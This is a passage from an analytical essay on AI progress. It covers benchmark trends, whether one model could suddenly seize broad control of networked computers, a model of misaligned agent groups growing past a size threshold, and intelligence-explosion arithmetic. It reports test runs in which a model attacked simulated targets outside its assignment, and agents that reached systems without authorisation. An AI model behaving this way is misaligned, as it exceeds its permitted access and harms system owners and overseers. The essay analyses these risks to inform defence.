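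Progress remained faster afterwards. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score has grown about 90 per cent faster since April 2024, at roughly 15 points a year. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. This looks like the pattern Grace noticed, a modest jump followed by a faster trend. The faster trend has been fairly steady for two years, whether or not AI's own help with research has contributed to the acceleration.

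The index also shows how coarse AI Impacts' scale is for this purpose. From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose by 41 points, or about five years of progress at the old rate. Even if the whole rise had happened overnight, it would have fallen short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a jump, so the absence of one in this period is not very informative. The index rose in steps of a few months' progress, not several years', which is more informative.

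### From almost nothing to almost everything

Progress looks much more dramatic on single tests. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September.

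When Epoch introduced FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. But those corrections can't explain most of the rise. Over roughly the same period, the index gained 17 points and stayed close to its trend.

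A simple model shows how both can be true. Suppose a model's ability rises by 15 points a year, and that its score on a certain test depends on how far its ability is above or below 160:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − 160)/2))

Ability rises by five points every four months, from 150 to 170, while the score goes from 0.7 per cent to 8, 50, 92 and then 99 per cent. Most of the improvement in the score comes in the middle eight months because the problems in this test are of similar difficulty, so a model that can solve one will soon be able to solve most of the others. The score would rise more gradually on a test with a wider range of difficulty, and more steeply with all-or-nothing scoring.

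The choice of tests exaggerates the effect. Researchers want a new benchmark to be difficult, so they pick problems that current models can't solve, and the first scores are near zero. If models later master the benchmark, scores have to rise steeply at some point. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often reach their maximum within two years of release. The tests that attract attention are usually ones that models have just mastered, a selection effect much like the one in AI Impacts' study. New benchmarks also have no earlier trend to compare with, so there is no good way to express the gain on ARC-AGI-3 in years of progress.

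The software around a model can also raise its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with a different harness, the program that connects a model to the test. The harness alone therefore accounted for a gap of 37 points. It used features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. Shah and colleagues regard this kind of improvement as a weakness in the evidence for continuity, because most studies keep the surrounding software fixed. They are particularly concerned that somebody outside the laboratory might find a technique that greatly improves models already in use, which would give every user the new ability at once.

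### What an average can hide

A combined index can make progress look smoother than it is. Suppose it averages forty tests and usually rises by 10 points a year. If a model suddenly goes from 0 to 100 per cent on one test, the index rises by 2.5 points, which looks like three months of ordinary progress. That is reasonable if the test is a board game, but badly misleading if it measures whether AI can do AI research without people, since that ability might matter more than the other thirty-nine together. Averaging also assumes that a gain in one ability can make up for a lack of another, when abilities may instead make each other more useful.

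An index also leaves out whatever its tests don't cover, and it becomes less sensitive as models approach full marks. If scores on thirty of the forty tests are near 100 per cent, a model that improves greatly at everything can raise its score much on only ten. Epoch's index adjusts for the difficulty of its tests, unlike a plain average, but no adjustment can make a test distinguish between good models if they all pass it.

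Jumps in narrow trends may not average out in broader ones. Grace expected broad trends, such as the top speed of all cars, to be smoother than narrow ones, such as the top speed of one make. But she noticed that a broad trend can bend sharply even when the narrow trend is smooth, if a steadily improving technology overtakes the old leader, as rockets did in altitude records.

### Longer and longer tasks

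METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, avoids some of these problems by measuring time. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and estimate the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. This length, called the model's time horizon, was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and about three and a half hours for GPT-5. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that time horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019.

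Claude Opus 4.6, which came out six months after GPT-5, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The slower doubling time would have predicted about 7 hours and the faster one about 15, so this was not a jump on either trend. It was a jump if progress is measured in hours gained. The horizon rose by about three and a half hours in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, then by more than eight hours in the next six months, which is nearly six years of progress at the earlier pace. Exponential growth fits the record much better than a constant gain in hours, so it is the right baseline. Still, somebody who needs AI for ten-hour tasks will experience the change as a jump.

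METR advises caution about its recent figures. In March 2026 it corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then scored "at least 16 hours", but METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current tasks include too few long ones. A model that could handle a month-long project might get about the same score as one that could barely manage three days. A jump in this range would matter most, but it would also be the hardest to detect.

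### Past the human level

The record is useful evidence about human-designed systems that are still below or near the human level. On broad measures, these systems have improved in steps worth months of progress, or perhaps a year or more around the arrival of o1. The nearest thing to a ten-year jump came in a board game that few people had worked on. A general jump of ten years would be unprecedented in AI, though another gain on the scale of o1 would not be surprising. This is moderately good evidence for Clune's view of the manual path, at least while people do most of the research and the methods stay roughly the same.

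The smooth record up to 2026 is much weaker evidence about what happens later. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that people on both sides of the argument have expected progress to be very fast once AI matches humans at every relevant skill. They disagree about how progress will go before then. If AI gradually takes over more of the research, progress should accelerate steadily beforehand. If AI can't improve itself at all until it crosses some threshold, progress could stay ordinary until that point and then change abruptly. Progress might look similar in the two cases for years, and the record so far fits the early part of either.

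Measurement gets harder at the same time. METR needs people to do the tasks first to learn how long they take, and for tests with known answers, someone has to be able to check those answers. Few people can write problems that the best systems fail, and at some point perhaps nobody will be able to. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several indicators at once, including private benchmarks and the length of tasks, with systems that look for sudden changes as well as extending old trends. They think the most relevant warning of a rapid gain is how much AI is speeding up AI research. For the jump in the transatlantic speed record, the indicator to watch was the range of aeroplanes.

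## Could a single large model suddenly gain broad control of digital systems?

A model could be dangerous long before it matched people at everything. An average over many tests can hide a leap in one worrying skill, such as breaking into computers. In this scenario, a company trains a single large model by its usual methods and, to everybody's surprise, the model can take control of a large share of the world's networked computers within days or weeks, even though the company's previous model could do nothing of the kind.

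According to notes on VoiceRank about an interview with Clune, he is instead concerned about agents that cause harm accidentally and people who use AI for destructive ends.

Two other works come closer to the claim that a single model could suddenly gain broad control of digital systems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines "sudden loss of control" as an AI rapidly becoming superintelligent through a fast takeoff or by improving itself. The claim doesn't require superintelligence, though, since a model could be a superhuman hacker and mediocre at everything else. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, mention Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents could take over internet infrastructure through botnets, networks of hijacked computers under remote control. The agents might be copies of one model, but the warning doesn't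 depend on their gaining this ability suddenly.

The fullest version of this scenario is Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*. A researcher leaves an experiment running overnight. The model's understanding improves sharply, which shows up on the training charts only as a small bump, and within days copies of it are running on rented and hijacked computers. Branwen set out to imagine a very fast takeoff using only known kinds of neural network. But the model comes from an evolutionary search, so the story illustrates Clune's second route, not the human-designed one.

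The claim has four premises: skill with computers becomes general within one generation of models, developers fail to foresee this, the model has or can get access to a great many systems, and defenders respond too slowly.

### How quickly models have learned to attack networks

In one test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has leading models attack a simulated computer network. A complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. One version of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts, and another version did so in 6 of 10.

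The first gain may be smaller than it looks, because average steps and complete attacks are different measures. If every step were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish all 32 about one time in five. But some steps are probably much harder than others, and a model may get stuck at the same one every time. If a successor then gets past that step, the number of complete attacks will rise abruptly. The gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be due to chance. If they were equally good, their nine successes would split at least as unevenly as six to three about 37 per cent of the time.

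These results are still consistent with Shah and colleagues' assumption that no model goes in a single step from being completely incapable of a task to doing it reliably. They accept that a moderately large jump carries some risk, but they worry most about dangers that involve complex plans, which require reliable performance. A model that fails four times in ten on a practice network isn't reliable. On a real network, a failed attempt may also alert the defenders, so the intruder may not get another try.

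A later result shows another large gain. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) describes the institute's tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's usual filters on cyber requests. The model completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The rate depends on a model's inclination to attack as well as its skill, so it is hard to say how much of the increase reflects better hacking.

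All these tests used simulations, which are weak evidence about organisations whose staff watch for intruders and shut them out. The tests also cover few kinds of system. Phones, bank records, power-station controllers and cloud services have different weaknesses, and a model would need to be good at attacking many of them to have general skill in the sense of the first premise.

A model might gain broad control without that much skill, though. According to an analysis of financial stability carried by DebateUS, many institutions rely on the same few software platforms, cloud providers and AI models, so one weakness can affect many of them. Finance also shares some of its digital infrastructure with energy, telecommunications and public services. An attacker who found a serious flaw in a very common program could reach many organisations even if they couldn't attack most other software.

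The evidence therefore supports rapid improvement at attacking networks within a generation or two of models, but not yet sudden mastery of computers in general.

### Did anybody see it coming?

Developers and testers had reason to expect models like these, though perhaps not quite so soon. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that progress on cyber tasks was faster than its earlier estimates of the trend.

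A model above an exponential trend is often only a few months early. The institute also estimated that METR's time horizons, measured at an 80 per cent success rate, were doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, a model with twice the expected horizon is 4.2 months ahead of the trend, and one with eight times the expected horizon is about a year ahead. If skill at attacking networks grows at a similar pace, even a result that looks shocking on a chart may be less than a year early. A year could matter a great deal to a company with old equipment, but it is a much smaller surprise than the claim requires.

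OpenAI's assessments of its models changed quickly in 2026. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous cybersecurity ability. Roughly, a model is "High" if it removes existing obstacles to carrying out attacks on a large scale, and "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 5 February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, the first time it had done so at a launch. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra was.

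OpenAI went from its first High model to its first Critical one in about seven months. That is very little time to design and install new protections, but we can infer little from it about how smooth the progress was. OpenAI applied the High label to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution, so that model may have been below the threshold, and Astra may be just above the Critical threshold or far above it. The two dates also don't show whether capability rose steadily or in spurts between them.

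OpenAI was also looking for this ability, and it first warned the public 25 days before confirming it. The strong form of the second premise is therefore false for the main developers, which now test for dangerous cyber skills and expect to find them. A weaker form is more plausible. People outside the laboratories may learn of a new ability only weeks before its release, and even a developer that foresees a model's abilities may not foresee how it will behave.

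### Access that people grant

In 2026, AI agents reached outside systems without authorisation during testing. Developers therefore can't assume that a model has only the access they meant to give it. But reaching some outside systems is much less than controlling a large share of the world's computers, so this only partly supports the third premise.

AI systems get most of their access from people who grant it, not by breaking in. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees far cleverer than humans and keep them in a laboratory. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, win elections and devise military strategies in exchange for food and entertainment, but they would seize power if they saw that it would get them more of either. Carlsmith thinks some people would find it very hard not to use them. Anyone who refused might lose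 a senate race or fall behind a business rival, and each new use would give the chimpanzees more influence outside the laboratory.

He expects the same pressure with AI. Nobody will knowingly deploy a system that is obviously useless or out of control, so the systems that spread will be those that proved useful and behaved well in tests. But tests can't cover every situation that later arises in use. And as more companies and governments become able to build powerful systems, at least one of them is more likely to be careless. He adds that many industries, such as pharmaceuticals, compete fiercely without a race to the bottom on safety, because regulation, legal liability and the market maintain standards.

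The access that companies have already given AI affects how suddenly a new model could gain control of digital systems. By the time a much more capable model appears, thousands of companies may have connected its predecessors to their email, code and payment systems. They could switch to the new model by changing a setting. If they did, it would have wide access from its first day, even if access to AI had expanded slowly for years.

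But ten thousand companies that use the same model run separate copies of it, and each copy has permission to use only its own company's systems. The model would have broad control only if the copies acted together or one copy kept extending its permissions. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that permissions matter more than intelligence. He defines an agent's control as the actions it can carry out with its current permissions, tools, physical access and institutional authorisations. Autocrats of ordinary ability have done enormous damage because they had so much control. He recommends splitting duties so that no account can take a critical action alone, and requiring separate approval for such actions. He concedes that companies have commercial reasons to give agents wide permissions and to avoid approvals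 that slow them down.

### Whether a group of agents would grow

Crawley and Tanaka ask when a group of misaligned agents that could acquire computers and start more agents would grow, and when it would die out. Misaligned here means pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. In their model, N is the number of agents, and the group makes one joint attempt to add members in each period of length τ. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N). If it succeeds, the group gains κ new members for each existing one. In every period the group also loses a fraction μ of its members, for example because somebody shuts them down or they run out of computing budget. The size of the group then changes according to

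τ dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ)

The group grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ. If agents work alone, their probability of success doesn't depend on how many there are. But if they cooperate, a larger group can search more possibilities and succeed more often, so the group shrinks below a threshold size and grows above it. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who with a colleague found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

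Suppose μ is 0.2 and κ is 0.5, so the group needs a success rate above 40 per cent to grow. Ten agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, and each tenfold increase in agents cuts the failure rate by about a fifth. A hundred agents then succeed about 29 per cent of the time and a thousand about 43 per cent. The success rate reaches 40 per cent at roughly 580 agents. A developer could test a hundred agents, watch the group shrink and wrongly conclude that a thousand would be equally harmless.

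On this model, broad control could arrive suddenly without any jump in the underlying AI's ability, because running more copies might be enough. Developers already run large groups for ordinary work. Crawley and Tanaka mention that OpenAI recently used about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematical problem. Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing group size gradually in controlled environments, measuring how ability changes, and estimating the threshold again for each new generation of models.

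The result depends heavily on two simplifications, which Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge. They assume that the agents never run short of computers to acquire, and that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one. In the example, a thousand agents gain about 21.6 per cent in each period and lose 20 per cent. If their number made them more conspicuous and losses rose to 22 per cent, the group would shrink. Real defenders would probably notice a thousand intruders sooner than ten. Crawley and Tanaka present the model as a framework for experiments and do not claim that its predictions are precise.

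### How much time defenders would have

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from a large collection of podcast interviews. Among others, they compared Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who considers catastrophic risks overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The two agree that human extinction would be unacceptable and about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

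LeCun points out that new technologies have always provoked countermeasures. He expects AI breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage for long. He also expects people's own AI assistants to protect them from manipulation by other AIs. Yampolskiy replies that existential risks, unlike ordinary failures of computer security, allow no second chance. He compares guaranteeing safety permanently to writing the most complex program ever with no bugs and keeping it bug-free for a century or more.

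Yampolskiy's standard is too demanding for the claim about digital control, because defenders don't need perfect software if they can notice an intruder and stop it before it controls most of the systems that matter. LeCun's countermeasures are more relevant, but they help only if people install them in time. In January 2003, a small worm called Slammer infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes, even though Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw six months earlier.

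AI may help with the first half of this problem, because a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's maintainers. Maintainers benefit most if they get the model first, which is one reason to release powerful models in stages. OpenAI has limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

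How much time staged release gains depends on how soon others catch up. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, still trail closed models in cyber ability, but that the gap is narrowing. It cites a July 2026 assessment by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, which compared the open-weight model Kimi K3 with leading closed models. Kimi K3's overall score rested on a single benchmark, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The testers had also switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison reflects what those models can do rather than what ordinary customers can get from them.

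If an open-weight model caught up nine months after defenders got early access, a cloud company that installs patches within a week would have plenty of time, but a hospital that needed a year to replace an old system would be exposed for three months. The financial analysis on DebateUS includes a similar warning: "Temporary containment is unlikely to substitute for durable defenses."

### Hardware and missing information

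Slammer could spread so fast partly because the whole worm was 376 bytes long. A large language model is much harder to copy. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fills a terabyte of memory, which is about thirteen data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, or more than sixty laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Laptops joined by ordinary internet connections would run it very slowly. Most devices a model might hijack, such as phones and home routers, couldn't hold it.

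This limits the number of copies that can run, but not the number of machines that one copy can command. People already control large botnets from a few computers, because each hijacked machine needs only a small program. A model could do the same, but its control would be broad and shallow. Many machines would carry out simple instructions, and few could deal with anything unexpected. To run many copies of itself, the model would need data-centre chips. These are expensive, and their owners monitor their use closely and can turn them off.

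Luuk makes a more general argument about the limits of intelligence. He writes that to cause a catastrophe quickly (within minutes to a couple of weeks), a superintelligent agent must already know what it needs or be able to find it out quickly. It must then quickly turn that knowledge into control and misuse the control before anyone intervenes. Reasoning can suggest which ideas are promising, but the agent often has to test them against the world, and being cleverer doesn't make a test run faster. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, but didn't detect it until 2012.

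He illustrates this with a simulation of agents that test one idea after another. Intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1, the probability that the agent goes straight to the best idea available instead of picking one at random. If a fraction r of the ideas are productive, the agent picks a productive one with probability

β + (1 − β)r

If half the ideas are productive, an ordinary agent with β = 0.1 picks a productive one 55 per cent of the time and a superintelligent agent with β = 0.9 does so 95 per cent of the time, so the superintelligent agent is only about 1.7 times as fast. If one idea in a hundred is productive, it is about 8.3 times as fast. Its advantage can never exceed a factor of nine, the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1.

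That ceiling follows from how Luuk sets up the model, so it is not much of a limit on real AI. With β = 0.001 for the ordinary agent, the ceiling would be 900. The simulation also gives both agents the same list of ideas, whereas a cleverer attacker might think of ideas nobody else would. Luuk's point about the time each test takes is stronger. When he made every test take a hundred times as long, even a perfect agent needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4, although the two versions of the task also differed slightly in other ways.

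Computers are the main exception to this argument, as Luuk acknowledges, because an agent can often test an idea about software in seconds and try many at once. Defences are the main thing that slows it down there. A model may not know how a bank has arranged its internal network until it probes the network, which may set off an alarm. Some actions may also need a person's approval.

Such approvals slow a fast agent by a larger factor than a slow one. If an ordinary attacker needs 100 days and a superhuman one needs one day, the superhuman attacker is 100 times faster. Five unavoidable approvals of two days each would raise those times to 110 and 11 days, making it only ten times faster. In Luuk's simulation of digital tasks, approvals reduced the superintelligent agent's lead over the ordinary one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. Approvals have no effect if the agent can bypass them. Some people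 believe that every complex system has a flaw that leads to its most important controls, and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk answers that the agent would also need enough information and access to exploit the flaw before anyone responded, and that whether it could do so depends on how people built the particular system.

The fourth premise is therefore plausible for badly maintained systems and for flaws in very common software. It is much less plausible for most of the world's important systems at once, because some require physical keys or several people's approval, and many owners could disconnect theirs after the first reports of an attack.

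### Where the design of the model matters

Permissions and patches work the same way whether people or an automated search designed the model. The model's origin matters more for the first two premises. A company training a new language model has the test results of earlier ones, and in 2026 those results gave at least some warning. An automated search would give similar warning only if somebody tested the ancestors of its best agents for such skills. However, a company training a language model in secret could also neglect its tests.

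Whether a model could suddenly gain broad control of digital systems may depend more on the hardware it needs than on who or what designed it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects human researchers to find a brain-like algorithm, though an automated search could also find one. If it ran well on a single gaming card, millions of privately owned computers could each hold a copy, and data-centre owners could no longer stop it by turning off their chips. Today's leading language models are far less efficient, and their size makes rapid copying one of the least plausible parts of the claim that one of them could suddenly take control.

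## How fast can progress become when AI does the research?

Network defenders need time between generations of models, and they would have less of it if AI took over the research that produces each generation. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Clune and Davidson, use "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven speed-up that squeezes years of advances into months or less. The paper concentrates on software, which includes architectures, learning algorithms, training data and the programs around a model, because a laboratory can use better software almost immediately. Better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

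Suppose AI does all the research at a company. A copy of the company's best model proposes a change to the training method, writes the code and tests the change on a small model, while thousands of other copies test other ideas. The company trains its next model with the changes that worked, and that model takes over the research. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved the tools around a fixed language model in a similar way, but this research feedback loop would improve the model too.

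The loop is also an outer loop in Clune's sense, with the training of each model as its inner loop. AI could work on all three of Clune's pillars by designing architectures, designing learning algorithms and creating the tasks that models train on. If the manual path and automated search differ in who controls the pillars, this would move language models from the first to the second, even if nobody decided to switch.

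An early version of an AI researcher already exists. Chan and colleagues describe a system that Clune helped build. It generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference, although workshops can have looser standards than the main conference.

### What would still separate it from an AI-GA

An AI-GA starts with simple ingredients and might use most of its compute before it produces anything useful. The research loop starts with models that can already write software and read scientific papers, so it is unlikely to behave like the bacteria bred for their IQ scores, which score close to zero for a long time and then shoot up. The loop also starts with methods people have developed, so it may keep refining those when a very different method would work better.

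People would also still choose the goal. Clune favours a search without a fixed target, but a company would more likely ask its AI researchers for something it can measure, such as lower training costs or higher mathematics scores. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be automated early partly because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. Such measures can be used to reward small improvements during the search and let people follow its progress.

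People would probably understand the results better too, at least at first, because a change to a training method comes as code and experimental records, which they can read. But millions of AI researchers would produce far more than a few thousand people could check. Chan and colleagues warn that people who take less part in the research could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find problems in it. Eventually, a laboratory might know little more than that each new model does better on its tests, which is roughly what the experimenter knows in Clune's scenario.

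### How long each doubling takes

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson and Daniel Eth examine whether the loop would accelerate or gradually slow down. They assume that the company's hardware stays the same, so all progress has to come from software.

In their simplest example, progress consists of papers, and one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Later improvements are harder to find. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up.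 Progress slows down when each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the last, and speeds up when it takes less than twice as much.

The general version needs three quantities. K is cumulative research effort, meaning all the work anyone has ever done on AI software. S is the level of software, measured by how much research AI can do each month on the company's hardware. The returns to research, r, are the number of times S doubles when K doubles once. If K and S both equal 1 at the moment when AI takes over all the research, then

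S = K^r

From that moment, the rate at which K grows is proportional to S:

dK/dt = cS

The constant c sets the initial pace. For S to double, K has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. The workforce is also twice as large as it was at the same stage of the previous doubling, so the time needed changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

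At r = 1 this factor is 1, every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Above 1, each is shorter. If the first doubling takes four months, the results are:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.8 years | 18 years |
| 1 | 1 | 4 months | 40 months |
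| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 weeks | 25 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 5 days | 13 months |

Ten doublings multiply S by 1,024, so the same chips can do the work of about a thousand times as many researchers. That isn't the same as a mind a thousand times cleverer, and nobody knows how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence. Greenblatt's figures imply that closing this gap would take about 38,000 times as much compute, or about fifteen doublings. If better software were as good as more compute, fifteen doublings would take about 30 months at r = 1.2 and a little under 14 months at r = 2, with the last five taking less than two weeks in total at r = 2.

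Both are medium takeoffs on Bostrom's scale, and a higher r would not make either of them fast. However high r is, each doubling needs at least as much effort as the one before, so it takes at least half as long. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings take at least about eight months.

A fast takeoff needs a much quicker start. For ten doublings to fit into a week, the first would have to take about two days at r = 2, or one day at r = 1.2. Even at r = 0.9, where each doubling takes longer than the last, ten would fit if the first took half a day. Whether a takeoff is fast on Bostrom's scale therefore depends more on how fast the loop starts than on whether it accelerates.

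### Why the loop might start quickly

Davidson and Eth expect progress to speed up sharply when AI can do all the research, because the workforce doing it would suddenly be much larger. The hardware used to train the first fully capable AI researcher could run many copies of it, perhaps millions, because of the compute overhang.

Chan and colleagues make a similar estimate for a single company, OpenAI, which they think has enough hardware to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an AI workforce of about 20 million, though they think it could be ten times smaller or larger. By comparison, leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers.

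The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computation to run than today's models. Forethought considers the possibility that the first such system will need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. The computation needed would fall as the software improved, but the takeoff would start more slowly.

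But AI is unlikely to match people at every part of AI research at once. By the time it matches experts at its weakest task, it should be well ahead of them at many others. People can also concentrate on whatever AI still can't do. Once AI does 95 per cent of the tasks, for example, the same researchers can put twenty times as much effort into each of the rest. Some of the speed-up would therefore come before full automation, and the final step would be less abrupt.

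Research would speed up by less than the workforce grows, because many researchers would duplicate each other's work and others would have to wait for results. If speed rose only with the square root of the workforce, going from 5,000 researchers to 20 million would make research 63 times faster. A doubling that used to take four months would then take about two days, which is still roughly the initial pace a fast takeoff needs. The upper bound is a speedup in proportion to the workforce, which would make research 4,000 times faster and cut the doubling to about three quarters of an hour.

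Davidson and Eth expect much less than this. They suggest that the doubling time for efficiency might fall from about six months to roughly one or two months. They use one month as an illustration when they also count new abilities. If the first doubling takes one month, ten doublings take about three months at r = 2, six months at r = 1.2 and four and a half years at r = 0.7. All of these are medium takeoffs. Even at r = 0.7, the software would improve roughly thirtyfold in the first ten months, so a loop that eventually slows down could still be very disruptive in its first year.

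### Estimating the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r from human-led research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the total effort grew. Davidson and Eth make a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm became 28 per cent more efficient each year on large problems, while American employment and degrees in computing grew by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4, though they advise particular caution about this figure.

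For image recognition, Davidson and Eth cite work by Epoch AI, which estimates r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch measures research effort by the number of people who published papers on the subject. Its central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For the amount of data that game-playing AI needs, the estimate is 1.6. They give most weight to image recognition because it uses the same kind of large neural network as today's leading systems.

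They then adjust these estimates by judgement. Most of the figures leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which might double r, and new abilities, which might double it again. This brings their range to roughly 1 to 4. But all the data come from a time when hardware was growing quickly, and their scenario assumes it stops growing, so they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2. They put the chance that progress would keep accelerating at 30 to 60 per cent, if hardware stays fixed and people don't slow progress down.

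If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings take 13 months at the top of that range and 341 years at the bottom.

The newer estimates that Chan and colleagues cite are not much more precise. Ho and Whitfill looked at three fields of AI research and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Two of the three 90 per cent intervals include values below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7. Using the average of these estimates and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months.

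One of the averages behind this calculation implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their joint output by about 2.6. This is odd, because models of research usually assume that output at most doubles, since people get in each other's way. If output exactly doubled and r stayed the same, the tenfold rise would take about 23 months. The conclusion still holds, but it depends on parameters that are hard to estimate from the data.

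The estimates of r may be too high, because some of the gains that researchers credit to better ideas, such as the transformer, may have depended on growing compute. With fixed hardware, researchers could no longer collect the easy improvements that become available at each new scale. Chan and colleagues also give reasons why the estimates might be too low. For example, a vast number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace a single genius, in which case making AI cleverer would help research more than the model accounts for.

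The value of r has to fall eventually, because there is a limit to what software can do on a given set of chips. Davidson and Eth see no reason for that limit to lie just above the human level. They estimate that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood. A training run of 10²⁷ operations uses a thousand times as many, so training could become a thousand times more efficient, about ten doublings, before it matched the brain. This suggests there is room for a large gain, but it doesn't show how hard the later doublings would be to find.

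### Experiments need hardware

AI researchers, like human ones, have to test their ideas, and fixed hardware limits how many experiments they can run. If a laboratory suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers, most of them might spend their time waiting to use its chips. The more experiments they could replace with thinking, the less this would slow them down.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, more of one input can largely make up for a lack of the other. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. Suppose researchers and compute are equally important at first, and the number of researchers then rises a thousandfold while compute stays fixed. In the usual formula, research output rises about 266-fold if σ is 2, but slightly less than doubles if σ is 0.5.

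*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during those years. If a company can easily replace researchers with compute, it should respond by using much more compute per researcher. The companies did so, and the paper's basic estimate of σ is 2.58.

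But a company may care more about how many experiments it can run at close to the size of its best models than about its total research compute. Those experiments became more expensive, because the models grew faster than compute got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu took this into account, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

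In that case, they find that software could improve explosively only if each advance made the next ones so much easier to find that even a fixed group of human researchers would cause an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible if the returns to research are high enough.

Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Both use only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had little information about how much compute went to research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company spent on training. That assumption makes the number of full-size experiments each company could run constant, and the second estimate depends on that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

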